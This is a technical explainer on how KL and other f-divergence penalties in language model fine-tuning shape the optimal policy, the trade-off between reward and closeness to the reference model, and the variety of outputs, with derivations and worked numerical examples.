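# KL and other f-divergence penalties in language model alignment: how the choice shapes the trade-off between reward and closeness to a reference model

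## Maximising reward while staying close to a reference model

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself while the rest of the objective pushes it towards responses that score well. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It belongs to a large family, the f-divergences, and other members can replace it in the objective. In practice, the penalty has nearly always been the reverse KL divergence. Researchers have studied the alternatives steadily only since about 2023, mostly in the hope of keeping more variety in a model's output or making the model less likely to exploit errors in its reward.

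A language model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores for its own behaviour, this assignment of probabilities is called a policy. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so most responses are extremely unlikely. Training changes these probabilities, and a divergence measures the overall change as a single number.

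### From preference pairs to a reward

Training usually begins with a model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good responses. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

People then read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. A second network, the reward model, learns to produce scores that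 make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

In the last step, policy optimisation, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four responses instead of the better of two, and about 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

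### What goes wrong with reward alone

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model for positive sentiment with no penalty. One continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced incoherent text. The reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Real reviews do not look like these strings, so a high score for them is a poor guide to what a reader would like. This failure is called over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the imperfect reward keeps rising.

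A better reward model would not remove the problem entirely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that expected reward is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so moving probability from any response to a higher-scoring one raises it. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every text.

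Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to care about the whole distribution even in translation and summarisation, where they concede there is a case for wanting only the single best answer. A model that still spreads its probability over several outputs can represent uncertainty, and a system that draws many samples and compares them often does better than one that returns only the most likely text. The case for a single best answer hardly applies to open-ended writing.

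### The objective and its budget form

The standard remedy is to maximise

E_π[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses, D is a divergence, and β is the penalty's weight. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write the objective for a general f-divergence and note that most implementations use reverse KL.

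A reverse KL penalty is easy to add to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled response, and the average of the log ratio over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL. They used the penalty to encourage some randomness and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In the story tasks it was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug showed how much of the fluency came from the penalty. It reversed the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language, and the model learned to write fluent text of the worst kind that labellers had been told to mark down.

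We can instead maximise reward subject to a limit on the divergence, D(π, π_ref) ≤ ε. The two versions have the same solutions. Suppose a policy maximises the penalised objective at some β and has divergence d. Any policy with more reward and a divergence no greater than d would score higher on that objective, so no such policy exists, and the first policy has the highest reward possible within the limit d. Conversely, expected reward is linear in π and the divergence is convex, so every limit that binds corresponds to some β, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, studied such penalties in general reinforcement learning, where the reference is the policy from the previous step, and they treat the two forms as differing only in which number the user sets.

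That choice still matters in practice because β sets only how much reward offsets each unit of divergence. The KL a run reaches also depends on the rewards and on how training goes. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for sentiment (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and let a controller adjust β. The controller raises β when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below, changing β by at most 2% per update.

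Practice has since moved towards small constant KL weights. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, and that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, also drop it. These systems learn largely from verifiable rewards (automatic checks of the answer), which are much harder to exploit than a reward model. Some of these recipes instead limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch of samples.

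### The family of f-divergences

Define the density ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which counts how many times likelier a response has become. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses drawn from the reference policy:

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[f(u)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The average of u under the reference is always 1, since it adds up the probabilities in π. Convexity then gives E[f(u)] ≥ f(E[u]) = f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the policies agree. For the same reason, adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f changes nothing, and two formulas that look different may define the same divergence.

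| Divergence | f(u) | Curvature at u = 1, f''(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | u log u | 1 |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | −log u | 1 |
| α-divergence (α not 0 or 1) | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) | ½[u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)] | ¼ |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | 1 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | none (a corner) |

The α-family, which has the derivative f'(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α, tends to reverse KL as α → 0 and to forward KL as α → 1, and is chi-squared at α = −1. JS compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and cannot exceed 1. The other divergences in the table can grow without limit, except for α-divergences with α strictly between 0 and 1.

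Definitions differ between papers, so readers need to check them each time. Belousov and Peters call u log u "KL" and −log u "reverse KL", while Lambert gives "standard KL" as another name for the forward direction. The direction of the α scale also differs. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the scale in the table, but the α of Belousov and Peters equals 1 minus this one, so their chi-squared is at α = 2. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the KL penalty is likewise the limit α → 1.

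Constants vary too. That paper, Wang and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all write chi-squared as (u − 1)², without the ½. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also use a JS formula that is twice the one above. These differences are harmless in a proof but double the penalty in an experiment.

### What each penalty charges for

Suppose the probability of one response changes, and the probabilities of all the others scale by the same factor so that the total stays 1. The table gives the divergence for three such changes.

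| Change in one response | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared | JS | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.0035 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 to 0.000001 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00056 | 0.00013 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the probability of a response rises from one in a million under the reference model to one in a hundred under the policy, a density ratio of 10,000. Reverse KL weights the logarithm of this ratio by the new probability, which gives 0.01 × log 10,000 = 0.092. The slight drop in the probability of all other responses subtracts 0.010. Forward KL weights by the old probability, so the response itself contributes almost nothing, and the penalty of 0.01 comes from the other responses losing 1% of their probability. Chi-squared squares the ratio, which gives ½ × 0.000001 × 10,000² = 50.

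The gap between the penalties widens for rarer responses. If the reference model had given the response a probability of one in a billion, the chi-squared penalty would be 50,000, the reverse KL penalty 0.15, and the forward KL penalty still 0.01.

The second row shows the opposite change, in which a common response almost disappears. Forward KL now gives a large logarithm a large weight, the response's reference probability of 0.1. The response contributes 0.1 × log 100,000, or 1.15, and the growth of the other responses subtracts 0.09. Reverse KL weights the lost response by its new probability, which is negligible, so nearly all of its 0.11 comes from the other responses growing by a ninth. If the response vanished completely, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would stay at 0.105 and chi-squared at 0.056.

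Chi-squared very heavily penalises raising the probability of text that the reference model would almost never produce, and forward KL heavily penalises dropping text that the reference model produces often. Reverse KL penalises both changes about equally, and neither very heavily. These comparisons treat each change in isolation. How a policy balances the penalties against reward across all responses has to be calculated separately, and depends on the reward and β as well as on f.

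### Measuring variety

Since one hope for the alternatives is more varied output, experiments need a measure of variety. Four are common.

Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses that the policy writes. It is high when probability spreads over many responses. Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short word sequences one text shares with others. It is the average BLEU score of the sampled responses, each compared with all the others, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of samples divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, so its distinct-1 is 0.83.

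Wang and colleagues applied all three measures to a dialogue model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 25 responses to each test prompt. Across six penalties, at a sampling temperature of 1.0, self-BLEU ranged from 0.834 to 0.880 and distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.210. Sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities as it generates text, directly affects these figures, so comparisons have to hold it constant. Gibberish would also score well on all three measures, so they mean little without a measure of quality.

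The fourth measure, pass@k, avoids that flaw where answers are checkable. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems. A model that solves each of two problems 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@10 falls to 50%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this pattern as a frequent result of training on verifiable rewards. However, pass@k reflects variety only when it makes a correct answer more likely, so wording the same proof in ten different ways does not raise it.

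### Comparing divergences fairly

Reverse KL and chi-squared penalties differ in strength even when both use β = 0.1. In the earlier example, a response's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.01. At this β, the gain in reward offsets the penalty only if the response beats the average reward of the others by at least 0.1 points under forward KL, 0.8 under reverse KL and 500 under chi-squared.

Close to the reference, the divergences differ mostly by a constant factor. For u near 1, a Taylor expansion gives f(u) ≈ f'(1)(u − 1) + ½f''(1)(u − 1)². The first term averages to zero under the reference, which leaves f''(1) times the chi-squared divergence. Belousov and Peters conclude that all smooth f-divergence penalties lead to the same solution when the policy takes small steps. In the third row of the cost table, a change from 0.10 to 0.11 incurs about the same penalty under reverse KL, forward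 KL and chi-squared, and about a quarter as much under JS, whose curvature is ¼. Equalising β × f''(1) therefore corrects for differences in convention, including stray factors of two. A JS penalty as defined here needs four times the β of a reverse KL penalty to match it near the reference.

However, trained policies often do not stay near the reference. At the 10 nats of KL that Ziegler's team allowed for sentiment, the geometric mean of the density ratio over the policy's responses is e^10, or about 22,000. An expansion around u = 1 does not help there, and no single factor converts β values from one divergence to another. The workable approach is to train with each penalty at a range of β values, using several seeds, and compare the resulting curves.

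The horizontal axis of these curves is usually reverse KL, which is convenient because an experimenter can estimate it by scoring the policy's own samples under the policy and the reference model. Practitioners also already monitor it for signs of a broken run, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The same book notes that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL than best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. A comparison of penalties should therefore hold the training method fixed.

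But a plot of reward against reverse KL favours the reverse KL penalty by construction. By the budget argument above, the exact optimum under that penalty has the highest reward of any policy with the same or lower reverse KL. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimal curve for their sentiment task and plotted their trained policies against it. A policy trained with a forward KL or chi-squared penalty can at best match this curve, however good its text is. A plot of reward against chi-squared divergence would instead favour the chi-squared penalty.

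The advantage is certain only if training reaches the optimum and the vertical axis shows the same reward that the policy trained on. If the axis shows an independent measure of quality instead, no penalty is guaranteed to do best. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a KL penalty raised the training reward that a policy reached at a given KL, but brought no measurable gain on a separate "gold" reward that stood in for true quality.

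Reporting more than one divergence also helps. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the best checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the reference and continued training from it with different weights on a reverse KL penalty. After 100 steps, larger weights had cut reverse KL drastically, but forward KL had fallen much more slowly. A plot showing only reverse KL would have made these policies look close to the reference, although they had lost much of its range of outputs. Measures that none of the compared penalties directly optimises are useful for the same reason. Wang and colleagues, for example, plotted reward against entropy as well as against divergence.

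## How the penalty determines the best policy

An f-divergence penalty grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from the reference model's. The optimal policy is the distribution that best balances this penalty against the reward, and training would reach it if it maximised the objective exactly. For almost every penalty in use, this policy has a short formula with one unknown number per prompt.

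The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A neural network is more constrained because it uses the same weights for every prompt, and training may stop well short of the optimum. The formulas still show what each penalty pushes the model towards.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt, and suppose the reference policy gives every response y a positive probability. With π(y) = π_ref(y)u(y), the objective becomes a sum over responses,

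Σ π_ref(y) [u(y) r(y) − β f(u(y))],

where the density ratios must satisfy Σ π_ref(y) u(y) = 1 and u(y) ≥ 0.

A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the condition on the sum. Subtracting λ(Σ π_ref(y) u(y) − 1) gives

Σ π_ref(y) [u(y)(r(y) − λ) − β f(u(y))] + λ.

Each bracket now involves only one response, so we can maximise the brackets separately. Here λ works as a price: a unit of probability on a response brings in r and costs λ, on top of the divergence penalty. The derivative with respect to u is zero when β f'(u) = r − λ. If f is strictly convex, f' always increases and therefore has an inverse, so

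u = (f')⁻¹(s), with s = (r − λ)/β.

For some penalties the bracket slopes downwards at u = 0, so the best choice is u = 0. Wang and colleagues account for this case with an extra multiplier for each response. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* includes the case in a general formula that returns zero when s is at or below the slope of f at zero.

The remaining unknown is λ. Raising λ lowers every positive u, so the total probability falls continuously, and exactly one value of λ makes it equal 1.

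The budget form of the objective leads to the same formula. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the budget to the average divergence across prompts, so β is the same for every prompt, while λ varies by prompt.

Adding any multiple of (u − 1) to f only shifts f' by a constant, which λ absorbs. The table below uses the multiple that makes f'(1) = 0, so s = 0 always means the probability is unchanged.

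| Penalty | f'(u) | Optimal density ratio u |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u | exp(s) |
| Forward KL | 1 − 1/u | 1/(1 − s) |
| α-divergence | (1 − u^(−α))/α | (1 − αs)^(−1/α) |
| JS | ½ log(2u/(1 + u)) | exp(2s)/(2 − exp(2s)) |
| Chi-squared | u − 1 | max(0, 1 + s) |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u − 1 + log u | W₀(exp(1 + s)) |

The doubled JS formula used by both Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues gives a density ratio of exp(s)/(2 − exp(s)). For negative α, the density ratio is zero when 1 − αs is below zero.

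The last row is the sum of the chi-squared and reverse KL penalties, with the same β on both. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) proposed this combination in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Its optimum satisfies u + log u = 1 + s, or equivalently u·e^u = e^(1+s). The solution is u = W₀(e^(1+s)), where W₀ is the Lambert function and W₀(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z. Huang and colleagues write W₀(e^s) because they leave the 1 inside λ.

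Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, reach the α-family formula by another route, in a setting where actions also affect later situations. They use the convex conjugate f*(s), the largest value of su − f(u) over all u ≥ 0, whose derivative is the optimal u. For a single prompt, λ is then the number that minimises

λ + β E_{π_ref}[f*((r − λ)/β)].

This is a convex problem in one variable. Its average is over responses from the reference policy, so samples from that policy are enough to estimate it.

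### What λ does

Because f'(1) = 0, a response whose reward equals λ is as likely as under the reference policy. Responses with higher rewards become more likely, and those with lower rewards become less likely. The average of u under the reference policy is 1, so responses can't all become more likely or all become less likely, and λ always lies between the lowest and highest reward.

Wu and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every reward raises λ by that constant and leaves the policy unchanged. This property is essential when the rewards come from preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model does not determine the constant.

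Two penalties have an explicit λ. For reverse KL it is β log Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and the solution takes its familiar form

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

For chi-squared, as long as no response's probability has been cut to zero, λ is the average reward of the reference policy, so u = 1 + (reward − λ)/β. Belousov and Peters explain that exponential and linear functions are the special cases in which λ can be separated from the reward inside the sum. They also show that a chi-squared penalty corresponds to the common reinforcement learning method of fitting a value function by least squares and weighting the log-likelihood of each action by its advantage.

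Forward KL generally needs a numerical search to find λ, but λ equals the average reward of the optimal policy. The average of f'(u) = 1 − 1/u over that policy is Σ π_ref(y)(u(y) − 1), which is zero. Since r − λ = β f'(u), the average of r − λ is also zero. A response therefore gains probability under forward KL only if its reward exceeds the policy's average reward after training, which is higher than the average before training.

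Rearranging the solution gives r − βf'(u) = λ for every response with positive probability, where λ depends only on the prompt. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states this condition for reverse KL and trains the policy to satisfy it. The condition has to hold for all these responses, whichever model generated them, so training can use samples from another model. In a small test with data from the reference policy, this method converged to the optimal policy, while an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not. DPO starts from the same equation, and λ cancels between the two responses in a pair.

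Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a full language model, because the sum runs over every possible text, but the calculation is easy for a short list of candidates. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* treats the two responses in each pair of a safety dataset as the only options and applies the reverse KL formula directly, with β = 0.3. The formula adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the log odds, so a lead of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by 2.7. On 74,000 training pairs, the resulting policy raised the average safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 and the average helpfulness score from −0.89 to −0.65. These scores come from the same fitted reward models that the policy maximised, so they confirm that the update works as intended but are not evidence that the responses are better.

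### When a response disappears entirely

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty can give a response a probability of exactly zero, but under a reverse KL penalty it never does. This is because the optimum depends on the slope of the penalty near zero, which is steep under reverse KL even though removing a response entirely adds little to the total penalty.

Under reverse KL, f'(u) = log u falls without limit as u approaches zero. Raising a response's probability slightly above zero therefore reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, so the best policy keeps some probability on the response however low its reward. Under chi-squared, the slope at zero is only −1, so raising the probability from zero reduces the penalty by at most β per unit of probability. This is too little to make up for a reward below λ − β, so the best policy gives such a response zero probability.

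In the α-family, the slope at zero is 1/α when α is negative, so the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability. When α is zero or positive, the slope is infinite and every response keeps a positive probability. Huang and colleagues call an infinite slope a barrier. Their method for training on preference pairs requires one, so they add the KL term to chi-squared. A language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so under a pure chi-squared penalty it can only approach an optimum that gives some responses zero probability.

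Total variation needs separate treatment because its f has a corner at u = 1 and is linear on either side. Moving a small amount of probability ε from a response with reward r to the best response, with reward r_max, raises expected reward by ε(r_max − r). It also raises total variation by ε, and so the penalty by βε. Both the reward gain and the penalty grow in proportion to ε, so when r_max − r exceeds β, the best policy moves all of the lower-reward response's probability to the best response.

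At the optimum, therefore, responses whose reward is more than β below the best lose all their probability to the best response, while other responses within β of the best keep their reference probability. If several responses tie for best, they can share the probability gained in any proportion. Wang and colleagues leave total variation to future work because their method needs an invertible f'.

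### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.6. The same β can be a stronger constraint under one penalty than under another, so the table uses a separate β for each penalty, chosen so that the optimal policy has an average reward of 1.36.

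| Penalty | β | λ | Worst (reward 0) | Middle (reward 1) | Best (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | – | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.640 | 0.360 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.540 | 0.410 |
| Reverse KL | 0.658 | 0.98 | 0.113 | 0.414 | 0.473 |
| JS | 3.195 | 1.17 | 0.158 | 0.325 | 0.518 |
| Forward KL | 0.7845 | 1.36 | 0.183 | 0.274 | 0.543 |

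For chi-squared, we can guess that the worst response gets zero probability, then check. At β = 0.5 the other two have density ratios 3 − 2λ and 5 − 2λ, so the total probability is 0.4(3 − 2λ) + 0.1(5 − 2λ) = 1.7 − λ, which equals 1 when λ = 0.7. The worst response would then have 1 + s = −0.4, and because this is negative, the guess is correct. The other two density ratios are 1.6 and 3.6. The worst response would get positive probability if β were above 0.6, and the middle one would also get zero probability if β were 0.1 or less.

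Under reverse KL, the best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(r/0.658), divided by the sum of these products, 4.42. The exponential factor is 1, 4.57 and 20.9 for the three responses. Under forward KL, each probability is π_ref·β/(λ + β − r), with denominators of 2.14, 1.14 and 0.14.

The five distinct trained policies reach the same average reward but distribute probability over the same three responses quite differently. The chi-squared policy never gives the worst response and usually gives the middle one. The forward KL policy gives the best response more than half the time but also gives the worst one 18% of the time. The reverse KL policy gives both the best and the worst responses more often than the chi-squared policy and less often than the forward KL policy.

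The middle column follows from λ. The middle response's reward is well above the reference average, and chi-squared raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.64. Under reverse KL, its reward is close to break-even and its probability hardly changes. Under forward KL, its reward is below the break-even value of 1.36 and its probability falls by almost a third.

The table leaves out total variation because no value of β gives a unique optimum that earns 1.36. Above β = 2, the optimum is the reference policy. Between 1 and 2, it is (0, 0.4, 0.6), which earns 1.6, and below 1, it is the policy that always gives the best response. At exactly β = 2, many policies tie, including (0.12, 0.4, 0.48), which earns 1.36. A small change in β can therefore change the optimal policy sharply or not at all.

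Wang and colleagues first write the optimum as π_ref·(f')⁻¹(r/β), divided by a constant to make the probabilities sum to one, and only later introduce λ. The first form is generally correct only for reverse KL, where (f')⁻¹ is an exponential and subtracting λ inside it is the same as dividing by a constant. In the example, with chi-squared at β = 0.5, dividing gives (0.227, 0.545, 0.227), which has a reward minus penalty of 0.91, while the true optimum reaches 1.03. Adding 10 points to every reward should have no effect on the policy, but it would move the version with division almost all the way back to the reference policy.

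### Limits on the density ratio, and rare responses

Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Since λ lies between those two rewards, s lies between −R/β and R/β. Substituting these bounds into the formulas gives limits on how far any probability can move.

Under a chi-squared penalty, with or without the KL term, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove this limit for the combined penalty, up to a constant factor. Reverse KL allows a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. Forward KL leaves even the worst response at least 1/(1 + R/β) of its reference probability, which is 1/11 here, while reverse KL can reduce it to about 1/22,000.

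Forward KL puts no upper limit on the density ratio when β is R or less, because the ratio, 1/(1 − s), grows without bound as s approaches 1. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) derive the corresponding condition on λ, which must be greater than the highest reward minus β. For JS, λ must be greater than the highest reward minus about 0.35β. One very high reward can therefore raise λ, however rarely the reference policy produces the response that earns it.

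In a variant of the example, the best response has a reference probability of one in a million, the other two have about 0.55 and 0.45, and every β is unchanged. Under forward KL, λ cannot fall below 2 − β = 1.2155. At that value, the worst and middle responses have a total probability of only 0.57. The remaining 0.43 goes to the best response, and would still do so if its reference probability were one in a billion. JS gives the best response a probability of 0.26, reverse KL gives it eight in a million, and chi-squared gives it four in a million.

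The effect disappears when β is above about 1.38. The two common responses can then fill the whole distribution under forward KL, and the share of the best response shrinks in proportion to its reference probability. Training on the policy's own samples would also seldom encounter a one-in-a-million response, so the 0.43 describes the optimum and is not a forecast. Still, it shows how much the best policy can depend on a single score, which is a serious problem if that score is wrong.

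### How strongly probability responds to reward

The differences at the two ends of the reward range have a common source. Differentiating βf'(u) = r − λ with λ fixed gives βf''(u) du = dr, and dividing by u gives the slope of log π with respect to reward:

d log π/dr = 1/(β·u·f''(u)).

The slope measures how much likelier, in relative terms, a slightly better response becomes. Keeping λ fixed is right for comparing two responses to the same prompt, because both have the same λ. If one response's reward rises while all others stay the same, λ rises too and cancels part of the gain. Under reverse KL, the net slope is then (1 − π(y))/β.

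| Penalty | u·f''(u) | Slope × β at u = 0.1 | at u = 1 | at u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 1/u | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| α-divergence | u^(−α) | 0.1^α | 1 | 10^α |
| JS | 1/(2(1 + u)) | 2.2 | 4 | 22 |
| Chi-squared | u | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 1 + u | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

With the doubled JS formula, the entry for JS is 1/(1 + u) and its slopes are half as large.

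Let u be a response's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Reverse KL is the only one of these penalties for which log u rises with reward at a constant slope, so one more point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β) whether its reward is low or high. Under forward KL, the slope increases with u, so a small difference in reward has little effect among poor responses and a large effect among the best ones. Chi-squared does the opposite, separating poor responses sharply and good ones only mildly.

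Zhang and Ba express the same contrast as a change of reward. The optimum under any of these penalties is also the optimum under reverse KL for a reshaped reward, β log u plus a constant. For forward KL, the reshaped reward is a convex function of the original, so it stretches the gaps between high scores. In the three-response example, reverse KL with β = 0.7845 and rewards of 0, 0.49 and 2.12 would reproduce the forward KL policy exactly. The curve depends on λ, which depends on the prompt and all of its responses, so a developer can't apply one fixed curve to a reward model's output.

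The curvature also shows that the pattern in the example is general. When log u is plotted against reward, reverse KL gives a straight line and forward KL a convex curve, which can cross a straight line at most twice. If the two policies earn the same average reward on a prompt, they must cross twice, because with only one crossing the policy with more probability above it would earn more. Forward KL therefore puts more probability than reverse KL on responses at both ends of the reward range and less on those in between. JS does the same. For chi-squared the curve is concave, so it puts less probability than reverse KL at both ends and more in between.

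Wu and colleagues' bound on how much a learner loses while still estimating the reward includes the largest value of 1/(u·f''(u)) as a constant. When this value is large, a small error in the estimate causes a large error in the policy. The constant is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL and below 1 for chi-squared plus KL. In simulations with ten possible actions and linear rewards, chi-squared plus KL also led to smaller losses than reverse KL. However, the combined penalty has a smaller constant partly because it is stronger. Wu and colleagues' version omits the ½, so its curvature at u = 1 is 3, and at the same β it is about three times as strong as reverse KL near the reference policy.

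### Equally rewarded responses keep their reference odds

In every formula above, the density ratio depends on the response only through its reward. Nothing else about the text enters, neither its length, nor its style, nor how common it was to begin with. Two responses to the same prompt with equal rewards thus have the same u, and if u is positive,

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂).

We can also prove, without a formula for the optimum, that the optimal policy gives equally rewarded responses the same density ratio. Suppose a policy gives two such responses different ratios, u₁ and u₂, and let p₁ and p₂ be their reference probabilities. Replacing both ratios with the weighted average (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂) preserves the pair's total probability and the expected reward. Because f is strictly convex, it also lowers the pair's contribution to the divergence, p₁f(u₁) + p₂f(u₂). The new policy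 has the same reward and a smaller divergence, so the original policy was not optimal.

The argument holds for every strictly convex f and any β. It also holds when the divergence is capped rather than penalized, provided the cap binds, because any divergence saved could be used to increase reward. It does not hold for total variation, whose f is piecewise linear, so responses tied for the highest reward can gain different shares of the added probability.

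Suppose the reference model writes one correct proof nine times as often as another, and both earn the same reward. The optimal policy keeps this nine-to-one ratio whether the penalty is reverse KL, forward KL or chi-squared, so none of these penalties adds variety that the reference model lacks. If rewards are always 0 or 1, the optimal policy has only two density ratios relative to the reference model for each prompt, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. All strictly convex penalties then have the same optimum at any given success rate.

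The result holds only when two responses have exactly the same reward, which is rare because reward models produce scores on a continuous scale. A small β also magnifies small differences in reward. With a reverse KL penalty and β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e², or about 7.4.

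## Why outputs lose variety even at the exact optimum

Language models often give less varied responses after reinforcement learning. The usual explanation, set out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), is the direction of the KL penalty. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, such as a group of similar, likely responses. On this account, reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning that a model that minimises it concentrates on one peak and leaves out the others, while forward KL is mass-covering and spreads the model over all of them. If the direction were the only cause, switching to a forward KL penalty would restore the lost variety.

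This explanation applies to a model too simple to match its target. It explains much less about a language model, because the target policy may itself have little variety.

### When reverse KL settles on one peak

Suppose the target is to write "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half, but the model has to choose the city and the country independently, so it cannot match the target. If it minimises reverse KL, it always writes the same correct pair, because putting any probability on "Paris, Italy", which never occurs in the target, makes the divergence infinite. If it minimises forward KL, it picks each city and each country half the time, so half of its outputs are mismatched. A model that sees the city before choosing the country can match the target exactly, and minimising either divergence makes it do so.

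GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found the same contrast in simulations. A bell curve with two adjustable parameters showed the textbook difference between the two directions of KL, but a model with a separate probability for every option reproduced a target with several peaks under either direction.

A language model is much closer to the flexible case, since it conditions each word on all the words before it. Mode-seeking could still matter during training, because the network shares its weights across prompts and a policy that learns from its own samples learns nothing about peaks it never samples. These problems can keep training from reaching the optimum, but outputs can lose variety even when training reaches it.

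### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Let G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z be the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty. Taking logarithms gives r = β(log G − log π_ref + log Z). Substituting this for the reward in the objective, we get

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G).

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to G. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.658, the reference policy scores 0.60 on the objective and the optimal policy scores 0.98. The difference of 0.38 equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies, which is 0.574. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence and notes that the same argument underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a complicated distribution with a manageable one.

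Two reverse KL divergences appear in this equation. The penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), helps determine G, while KL(π‖G) measures how far the policy still is from G. The mode-seeking account concerns only KL(π‖G), which is zero at the optimum.

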